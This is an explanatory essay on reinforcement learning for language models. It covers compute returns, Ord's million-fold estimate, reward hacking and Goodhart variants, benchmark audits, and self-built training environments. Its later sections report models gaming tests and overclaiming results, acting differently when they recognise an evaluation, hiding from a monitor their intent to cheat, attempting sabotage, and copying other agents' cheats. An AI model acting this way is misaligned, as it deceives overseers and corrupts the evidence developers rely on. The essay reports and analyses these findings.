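Over a short stretch, a straight line and an S-shaped curve look almost the same. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and each curve explained more than 99% of the variation on average. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line. The other, which started from the same pretrained model but also trained on some coding problems,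 levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both curves predicted scores on coding and planning less reliably than scores on mathematics, so an accurate forecast in one subject is weak evidence about a general-purpose model.

The returns also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained small models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly fixed amount to the score, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

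Better pretraining can increase the gains from a given RL budget. Shen and colleagues calculate that the best share of compute to spend on RL rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a chess model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages probably don't apply to leading language models, but the upward trend might. It suggests that a large RL budget doesn't necessarily mean a lab has run out of better options. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute.

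### Ord's million-fold estimate

Leading labs publish few such measurements. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to estimate the returns from charts OpenAI released with o1 and o3. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the two o1 charts, but both axes were logarithmic and each covered about a 100-fold increase in compute.

One chart showed that a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. The other showed that the score rose from about 20% to 80% when the trained model used 100 times as much compute to reason in writing before it answered.

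A tenfold increase therefore raised the score by about 16 percentage points for RL and 30 for thinking. Ord concluded that RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases to achieve the same gain. If 100 times more thinking takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same gain through RL would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute.

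Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking to match the benefit of 100 times more training. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases, and RL needs twice as many as thinking does for the same gain. One GPT-sized jump would therefore take six tenfold increases in RL compute, or about a million times more.

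Until then, scaling up RL had seemed to bring large gains for little extra compute because it started from such a small base. Ord guessed that o1's RL used about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. The table shows how each further tenfold increase in RL changes total training compute.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the row above |
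|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. From there, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. A million-fold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 chips, so it would need two or three data centres of that size for every chip in the original.

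Ord also argued that most of the gains from RL came from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. RL improved o1's answers somewhat even at a fixed length, but the larger gain came from letting the model write about 30 times as much. This longer reasoning adds to the company's costs every time someone asks a question, whereas training is a one-time cost.

### What critics of the estimate say

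The slopes come fairly directly from OpenAI's charts, but the figure of one million depends on multiplying several rough conversion rates to get an exponent. On Ord's figures, RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain. One reader guessed that the true multiple was between 1.5 and 2, in which case a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. Starting from Grok 4's position, total training compute would rise 500-fold to 5,000-fold, which is still enormous but a small fraction of Ord's figure.

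The same reader found a gap in Ord's explanation. Ord had connected the shallow slope to the fact that RL learns much less than pretraining from each unit of compute. But suppose RL is always 10,000 times less efficient. If performance rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, then

performance = a + b × log₁₀(C ÷ 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀ C

The constant inefficiency lowers the whole line by 4*b* points but leaves its slope unchanged. The slope is shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, a point Ord accepted.

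Training steps take more compute as the model's attempts get longer. The answers of DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If each tenfold increase in steps brings the same gain, each tenfold increase in compute would then bring only half that gain. Labs could save some of this compute by limiting the length of answers, but in Khatri and colleagues' experiments longer answers raised the performance ceiling.

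A different objection is that thinking can't always replace RL. More thinking eventually stops helping, and more RL raises the level at which that happens. GPT-5 with a very large thinking budget does much better than GPT-4 with one, and giving GPT-4 still more time would not close the gap. Ord's exchange rate between RL and thinking therefore applies only where extra thinking still helps. A lab has good reason to do more RL even when extra thinking appears to need less compute.

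Ord agreed that RL lets models benefit from more thinking, but replied that users then have to pay for that thinking. Many people pay about $1 a day for an AI subscription, but few would pay $1,000 for a model that thinks 1,000 times longer. His critic expected customers to pay much more once models could do longer and more valuable tasks. That seems plausible for businesses, which already pay people for such work, but not for most personal use.

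The comparison between RL and pretraining also leaves out differences in what they can teach. A company may need RL to teach a model to use its accounting system because hardly any web pages show how it is used. The company could sensibly spend most of its compute on teaching such skills even if pretraining were a more efficient way to improve everything else.

There is also some evidence that RL has improved models by far more than its early share of compute would suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses what RL adds. In his figures, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has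 a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons don't separate the effect of RL from that of the longer thinking it made possible, so they are compatible with Ord's view of where the gains came from.

Ord's lines reflect the tasks and methods that OpenAI had at the time. When RL was a small part of the cost of training, adding compute was easier than building good tasks, but a model that trains too long on a limited set of tasks begins to overfit. As compute becomes the larger expense, labs have more reason to spend on better tasks instead. Better algorithms also help, as the ScaleRL experiments show. Continued improvements in tasks and algorithms could keep RL worthwhile well beyond the point where Ord's estimate implies a lab should stop, but without them it may not be.

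### How much one score can teach

The argument about information is still a serious one, because it applies most strongly to the long tasks that labs want to train on next. Researchers measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

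A pass/fail score provides one bit of information per attempt when the pass rate is 50%. This falls to 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.14 at 2% and about 0.01 at 0.1%, because the result becomes easier to guess in advance.

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

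But the number of bits a model learns is a poor measure of its ability. Much of what it learns in pretraining concerns which word is likely to come next on a particular kind of web page. A single bit that makes it more likely to check its own work could be far more useful. o3 and GPT-4o differ much more than they would if capability depended only on the number of bits.

Graders can also provide more information. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes pass-or-fail rewards as taking little compute but providing little information. Rules that reward partial progress give the model more to learn from, and a second model can score the intermediate steps, though running it takes compute. Reflection AI's judges already mark office work against separate criteria. Marks on ten independent criteria, each met half the time, would contain ten bits of information, but the final reward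 of 1 or 0 keeps at most one. Using all the marks would help the model learn faster, but would also reward it for work that meets the easy criteria and fails at the main task.

### The slowdown that was supposed to come

In early 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* used the argument about RL's share of compute to forecast AI progress. The length of tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. The essay's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and return fully to the older pace in 2027. Labs had been able to increase RL quickly because it used so little of their compute, but once it used a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total compute.

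A cheap, one-time increase in RL explains the start of the earlier acceleration better than AI improving itself does. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and RL. One critic of more dramatic interpretations noted that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up the labs' own research much.

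Some readers of the forecast thought they could already see the slowdown, because growth seemed to have returned to its old rate after o3 when they counted only tasks that models complete 80% of the time, rather than 50%.

The main trend had not slowed by late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. This does not yet count against the forecast for 2027. The essay had also allowed for the possibility that models would become useful enough to speed up research and accelerate progress.

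It is hard to say why the slowdown didn't come, because most labs don't publish how they divide their compute. Companies other than xAI may still have had room to scale up RL. Better tasks and methods may have raised the limit on what RL can achieve, or better pretrained models may have made each unit of RL compute more productive, as in the chess experiments. Faster AI-assisted research could have contributed to any of these.

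Some of the continued rise may also come from letting models think for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that giving agents more compute on a test raises their measured ability and changes how fast the best models seem to be improving. If larger compute budgets have kept the trend going, Ord could be right about the poor returns to RL even though progress has not slowed, and companies would be paying more to run their models.

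## Reward hacking: when the score rises and the ability does not

More compute, better tasks and longer attempts all raise the grader's score. But a grader measures only what its author thought to check, and RL strengthens whatever behavior earns the score. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the work the author had in mind. The calendar program with a single hard-coded leap day is a simple example.

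Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that robustness against reward hacking is the most important quality of a good environment. One founder said that checking a grader for possible hacks takes "many many iterations". A company that misses a hack pays for the training, considers the weakness fixed, and moves on to the next one with a model that has learned nothing useful or has learned to cheat.

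### Four ways for a score to go wrong

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, all of which can occur in a training environment.

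Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. If a judging model makes small random errors when it scores reports, the reports with the highest scores will be better than average, but random errors will also have inflated their scores. Training on these reports still helps. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when training pushes work outside the range in which the measure was reliable. For example, three-page reports may well be better than one-page reports, but a judge that has learned to score longer reports higher will also favor thirty-page reports, even though nobody has checked whether the extra length still makes them better.

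In causal Goodhart, the score correlates with quality only because a third factor causes both. For example, careful programmers tend to write correct code and leave clear notes about it. If a grader rewards the notes, it will get more notes, but the code may not improve.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with a goal of its own. The company wants a working date parser, but RL gives the model an incentive to pass the tests, and the model finds a way to pass them that the company overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "cobra effect", after the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The hard-coded date is an example of adversarial Goodhart, as is most of what engineers call reward hacking.

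A lab can reduce noise by averaging several judges, but averaging does not correct a flaw that all the judges share and the model has learned to exploit.

### How much training an imperfect grader can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of reward hacking at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the imitations. At first the true quality rose along with the imitations' scores, but later it fell while those scores kept rising.

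One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest mark. The other is RL. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each:

quality gain, best of *n* = d × (α − β × d)

quality gain, RL = d × (α − β × log d)

Here *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance). The coefficient α measures the early benefit, and β measures the damage from relying on the grader where it is unreliable. With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With RL, it falls back to that level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

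With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-*n* would give:

| Answers to choose from | d | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A lab that let this grader choose among 24 million answers would do no better than if it had picked one at random.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model *k* times during training would add β × d × log *k* to the final quality. By that formula, going from one version to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

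They also found that a language model with 6 billion weights did not over-optimise noticeably sooner than one with 1.2 billion. If this still held, it would help a repair loop. But they tried only two sizes, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose. The formulas might fail for stronger models, so they are not a reliable guide to the agents of 2026.

More recent work suggests that improving feedback can take far more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied graders that learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the distance the model moves or the logarithm of the number of pairs, whichever is smaller. If the number of pairs is the limit, doubling the gain from a thousand pairs would take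 about a trillion, because the logarithm has to quadruple. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 pairs very well, but it doesn't apply to unit tests, because they don't learn preferences from examples.

Unit tests have a different weakness: a test suite can be right about almost every program and still give full marks to a worthless one, and RL is an efficient way of finding that program. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimising a measure too hard depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Optimising too hard is useless if such errors are rare enough, and harmful if they are more common.

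### Why cheating is worst on hard tasks

Suppose a model truly solves a task in 2% of its attempts, and in another 1% it cheats without the grader noticing. A third of the rewarded attempts are then cheats. In general,

share of rewards that go to cheats = c ÷ (s + c)

where *s* is the rate of true solutions and *c* the rate of undetected cheats. With *c* fixed at 1%:

| True solutions | Share of rewards that go to cheats |
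|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

GRPO gives a cheat the same advantage as a true solution. Suppose a model truly solves a task in 0.1% of attempts and cheats in 1%. If training multiplied both rates by 80, they would reach 8% and 80%. The pass rate would rise by about 87 percentage points, but only about 8 of those points would reflect greater ability.

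The usual difficulty filters don't catch this problem and may make it worse. In 64 attempts at that task, the model has a 6% chance of solving it properly at least once and a 47% chance of cheating successfully at least once. If a lab keeps only tasks with at least one success in 64 attempts, and this task passes, the faulty grader will usually be the reason. Even an impossible task will seem ideally difficult if the model can cheat on it in 3% of attempts.

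When a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, undetected cheating must stay below one attempt in 90 to keep cheats under a tenth of the rewards. When it succeeds on 0.1%, the limit is one in 9,000. Graders therefore have to become a hundred times more reliable as the success rate falls a hundredfold, and reliable grading is most difficult on longer, messier tasks.

Raising task difficulty gradually keeps most of the rewarded solutions honest. If the model already solves a task honestly 30% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, only about 3% of the rewards come from cheating. But the cheating rate probably rises when the model can't find an honest solution.

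### What audits of coding tests found

Graders also make the opposite mistake of failing correct work. This also favors cheating, because fewer honest attempts earn a reward. If the tests fail half of all correct solutions, the 2% in the first example drops to 1%, and cheating attempts earn half of the rewards instead of a third.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier found mostly this kind of fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the audit covered 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The 59.4% fault rate therefore applies only to those tasks. They included 82 faulty ones, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty.

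In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that weren't specified in the description. One test called a function by a name that wasn't in the problem, so a working fix with any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

A model can still pass some of these tasks if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a specific setting, which GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning from the software's later release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. Like reward hacking, remembering an answer raises the score without improving the ability, though it isn't quite the same thing.

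OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers judged 249 of those tasks broken, leaving 482. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes must be on tasks the reviewers judged broken. Some of those passes may be valid, since a broken task isn't always impossible, but they still give reason to doubt the rise as a measure of progress.

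### How often current models cheat

Measured rates of cheating have been falling. Barber and Denain wrote in January 2026 that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. Anthropic tests its models on coding problems that have no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when the instructions warned against it. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the warning cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

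Claude Fable 5.2 looked better still in November. It cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of environments with built-in temptations to cheat, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

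Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, so some of the improvement may well be real, but it is hard to tell how much because a model can also recognise a test without being told. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigation of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

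The remaining cheats are also harder to spot. peralice read some attempts that the graders had marked as cheating and at first thought they were false alarms. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had said its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. On another task, known to have an exploitable grader, the model did an unusual amount of work outside the part the grader measured. After a couple of days' research, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The large improvement was in specific, recognisable exploits.

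Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports similarly mixed results. The model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has finished a task. But it is also among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

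Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intention to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in their reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

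In a repair loop, the rate of undetected cheating matters more than the total rate. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its attempts and the lab catches 99% of the cheats, so that 0.3% of attempts are undetected cheats. If the next model cheats in only 10% of its attempts but the lab catches 95% of the cheats, that figure rises to 0.5%, and the training data gets worse even though total cheating has fallen by two thirds.

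*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale, and points to a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. That can be true even while the measured rates fall, because a stronger model can do far more when it does cheat. But one incident doesn't show how often models cheat, and for ordinary tasks like repairing spreadsheets and date parsers, the falling rates are probably the better guide.

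### Does cheating spread?

A hack may affect more than the task on which the model learned it, in which case a lab could not simply fix that task and carry on. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), one of several such studies Vaid cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in some of the company's own coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including attempting sabotage.

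They partly remedied this by telling the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, but the model still learned to cheat and so still lacked the skill that the lab wanted.

Vaid tested whether cheating also spreads between agents that work together, without any training. The agents received programming problems in which one expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade them to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

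Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% cheated if the record included a cheat labelled as accepted, and 4% cheated if it held only honest work. When agents saw no cheat, telling them in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68. Every RL run gives a model the same information about what is accepted through its rewards.

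Detecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the warning came after acceptance, 82% of agents still cheated.

These numbers shouldn't be generalized to all AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also notes another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

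The cheating also faded when the context changed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

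The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so the cheating habit could persist only through the text the agents were given. If a lab trained models on records of such teamwork, the habit could enter the weights. Vaid leaves open whether the cheating would then last.

### What hacking would do to a takeoff

In the mildest case, reward hacking adds a fixed amount of work to every repair. In the earlier example of a 100-hour repair, 20 hours went on checking graders. If hacking doubled that, each repair would take 120 hours and the same staff would complete a sixth fewer. A fixed increase like this would delay an explosion but not prevent one, because growth that was speeding up would still speed up, from a lower level. A lab can also lose time by pausing work. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest RL work in 2026 because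 of what the training data was teaching its models.

The share of effort spent guarding against reward hacking is unlikely to stay fixed, however. If harder tasks need far more reliable graders, checking will take up a growing share of each repair, and at some point further training will improve cheating more than ability. That would limit how far training can raise ability, and the limit would vary by kind of work. It should be highest where a program can check the whole result, and lower for legal advice or business plans, where a model grades the work against a rubric.

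Reward hacking may be especially hard to prevent in work governed by written rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulations of social institutions, with rewards for doing well under the rules. According to Clark in *Import AI 460*, 32 of the 72 environments came from real regulations with known loopholes that legislators or regulators had since closed, and the researchers removed those fixes. The trained models found 61% of these historical loopholes without any direct instruction to look for them. Clark, who works at Anthropic, is not at all surprised, since he sees the tasks as basically tests of capability. This is a problem for a repair loop, because a model good enough to find a gap in a securities rule can also find one in a rubric, which its lawyers had much less time to fix.

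Worse, the loop could amplify its own errors. Suppose models help to write the next graders, and each generation lets through 1.5 times as many cheats as the last. A cheating rate of 1% would rise to 7.6% after five generations, whereas with a multiplication factor of 0.7 it would fall below 0.2%. Anthropic's finding that learned cheating spreads to other behaviour is a reason to worry that the factor could exceed 1. Vaid's agents provide mixed evidence, since they copied cheats readily but dropped the habit on a new problem. Nobody has published a measurement of the factor across several generations of real training, and it would depend heavily on how well labs check machine-made tasks.

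Better models could also push the factor below 1. Much of the work of securing a grader is reading code, running tests and looking through failed attempts, and models have become good at all three. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and says such faults are easier to detect than they would have been a short time before. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models were also harder to exploit. In coding, where an agent can run the program to check it, this is a good reason to expect the extra work of securing graders to remain manageable.

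With a researcher making the final decision, OpenAI's agents found 200 broken tasks in the benchmark, and the human engineers found 249. They disagreed most about tests that check too little and let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the agents' review is less reassuring about the cheats that matter most.

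## Models that build their own training environments

If models could write sound tasks and graders, a company would no longer need people to build each new batch. A model would propose tasks and write a grader for each one. Automatic filters would discard tasks that are broken, too easy or too hard. The model would train on the rest, and the improved model would write the next batch. Researchers have been running small versions of this loop since 2025.

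Training a model in environments it built itself can work only because many tasks are much easier to set and check than to solve. On such tasks, a model may be able to mark answers to problems it can't yet solve.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Suppose a model adds 8 and 13 to get 21, puts them in a list with 3, 4 and 10, and asks for numbers from the list that sum to 21. The model knows one answer because it started from 8 and 13. A list of five numbers allows only 31 selections, but a list of 40 allows about a trillion, and checking an answer still only requires adding the selected numbers. A good grader accepts any valid answer, including 3, 8 and 10, which the model may not have noticed. It must also check that every number comes from the list, or it would accept "21" as an answer.

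*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this puzzle to illustrate a gap that lasts as the model improves, because the builder can always make the list longer. It also describes a different kind of gap, in which a model can write a short program that finds the quickest route through a network but makes mistakes when it works through the same steps in words. The program can then check the model's reasoning on any number of new networks. An agent that can run code would just run the program, so this training is worthwhile only if careful reasoning transfers to problems that no short program solves.

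Some office work has the same property. A model could plant a duplicate payment in a set of accounts and train another copy of itself to find it. But the copy would practice only on the kinds of error the model can already come up with, and the method doesn't work for judgments such as whether a company should settle a lawsuit, because the model can't set the right answer in advance.

### EvoEnv step by step

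In EvoEnv, the system that Shi and colleagues built at Tencent, one model writes environments and solves the problems in them. It starts with ten example programs covering subjects such as sorting, networks and number sequences. Each environment is a Python program that generates new problems, phrases them as questions and scores the answers, so the model can reuse it.

At every training step the model writes 128 candidate programs. A candidate must pass four kinds of test:

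1. Mechanical checks. The program has to run, produce varied problems, and produce the same problem again from the same random seed. Its grader has to accept the stored answer and reject altered or malformed ones.
2. Self-review. The model reads the code alongside sample problems and looks for mistakes, such as a program that computes something other than what the question asks. It does this three times, and one rejection is enough to exclude the program.
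3. Difficulty. The model tries eight problems from the program, which survives only if the model solves some of them but not all. The reward for writing a program is highest when the model solves about 30%.
4. Novelty. The system compares the program's wording and code with those of earlier programs and excludes near-copies.

The surviving programs join a pool from which the model draws practice problems. A program leaves the pool after five rounds of use, but it can still serve as an example when the model writes new ones.

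Self-review is the riskiest step, because the model is checking its own work. Shi and colleagues tested it on 79 programs that had passed the mechanical checks, using GPT-5.4, a stronger model, to judge which were faulty. A single review caught about a third of the faulty programs, while three reviews caught 88%. GPT-5.4 judged four of the 44 programs that passed all three reviews to be faulty. The review only decides whether a program enters the pool and doesn't affect the reward for writing it. If it did, the model would learn to write whatever passes its own review.

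Shi and colleagues compared EvoEnv with three other ways of training the same models. DAPO used a fixed set of mathematics problems, and RLVE used hand-built environments. In R-Zero, a system from 2025, a model writes its own questions and treats its most common answer as correct. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
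|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| RLVE | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| DAPO | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most interesting case because it was already a strong reasoning model for its size. EvoEnv improved it, while the other methods made it worse. Shi and colleagues think a fixed set of problems no longer matched what the model needed to learn.

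The gain of 2.4 points is small, however, and more than half of it comes from three tests that the researchers ran only once. The comparison with RLVE also matches the number of training steps rather than the total compute, and EvoEnv spent extra compute on writing and reviewing programs. Still, the same pattern in three models makes luck an unlikely explanation for the whole result. The filters mattered too. Without the reward for novelty the gain shrank to 0.6 points, and without the rewards for validity and difficulty it shrank to 0.5. (These figures leave out one of the eight tests.)

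EvoEnv also provides direct evidence on whether a model gets better at building environments, which the direct route requires. In the run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of candidates passing a late stage of validation rose from 42% in the first ten steps to 63% in the last ten, so the model produced about 1.5 times as many usable programs from the same number of candidates. But the training rewarded the model for producing usable programs, so the improvement isn't a side effect of learning to solve problems. There is also little left to gain by this measure, since a model that never failed would produce only 1.6 times as many usable programs as this one did in the last ten steps.

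The model wrote 840 accepted environments in 100 steps, but their subjects stayed narrow, and number theory appeared in 68% of them. One from step 69, called SubsetCycleGCD_PrimeChain, combines subset selection, a cycle, common divisors and prime numbers. It is harder than the original examples, but mostly because it joins familiar parts. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the method would work for open-ended judgement or for agents that use tools.

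### How long the gains last

All the EvoEnv runs stopped after 100 steps. In that time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on 50 handmade environments it had not trained on rose from 72.4% to 80.4%, while training on a fixed set left it at about 72%. The gains lasted for the whole run, but an explosion would need them to last through many successively better environment-building models, and 100 steps are little evidence of whether they would.

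Absolute Zero, an earlier system from 2025, also generated its own exercises, which were questions about small programs, and ran the code to check the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that Absolute Zero and R-Zero both let the tasks change but keep the method of checking answers fixed. This limits such a system to subjects its checker can handle, however many rounds it runs.

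The largest gains came from a system in which a different model built the training environments. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 make 500 command-line environments harder, up to 15 times each, by changing the situation, requiring a rarer skill or adding steps. In every new version, a reference solution had to pass and an empty answer had to fail. They trained two smaller Qwen models for 200 steps, moving on to a harder version once the model could reliably solve the current one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate test of command-line work, the models improved by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points, to peaks of 71.5% and 64.9%.

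This is good evidence that AI can build useful environments, but the fifteen generations of environments don't show repeated self-improvement, because the builder was much stronger than the models being trained and learned nothing from their progress. People also reviewed the environments while Fan and colleagues were developing the system, and turned the faults they found into new rules for the automatic checks.

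One result suggests that a leading model could set itself useful exercises. When Claude Opus 5 was set to change tasks more each time, its pass rate on the later versions fell to zero, as did those of two other strong models. It had apparently built tasks that it couldn't solve, even though each came with a working solution. This is the gap between solving a task and checking a solution, here in realistic computer work rather than number puzzles. But a faulty test, such as one that requires a file name the task never states, would also produce a pass rate of zero, and the reference solution would still pass. The system checked for poor quality, but such faults have survived human screening in popular coding benchmarks.

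Fan and colleagues also tested a method closer to the repair cycle. Every 50 steps, Claude Opus 5 studied the learner's failures and built new environments around them. With the same total number of environments, this method raised the two models' scores only to 62.9% and 55.1%. Fan and colleagues argue that a model's failures reveal weaknesses only in situations it has already met, and that failures become rare as training succeeds. If that holds for larger models, companies may do better to keep making their environments harder in general than to target individual failures.

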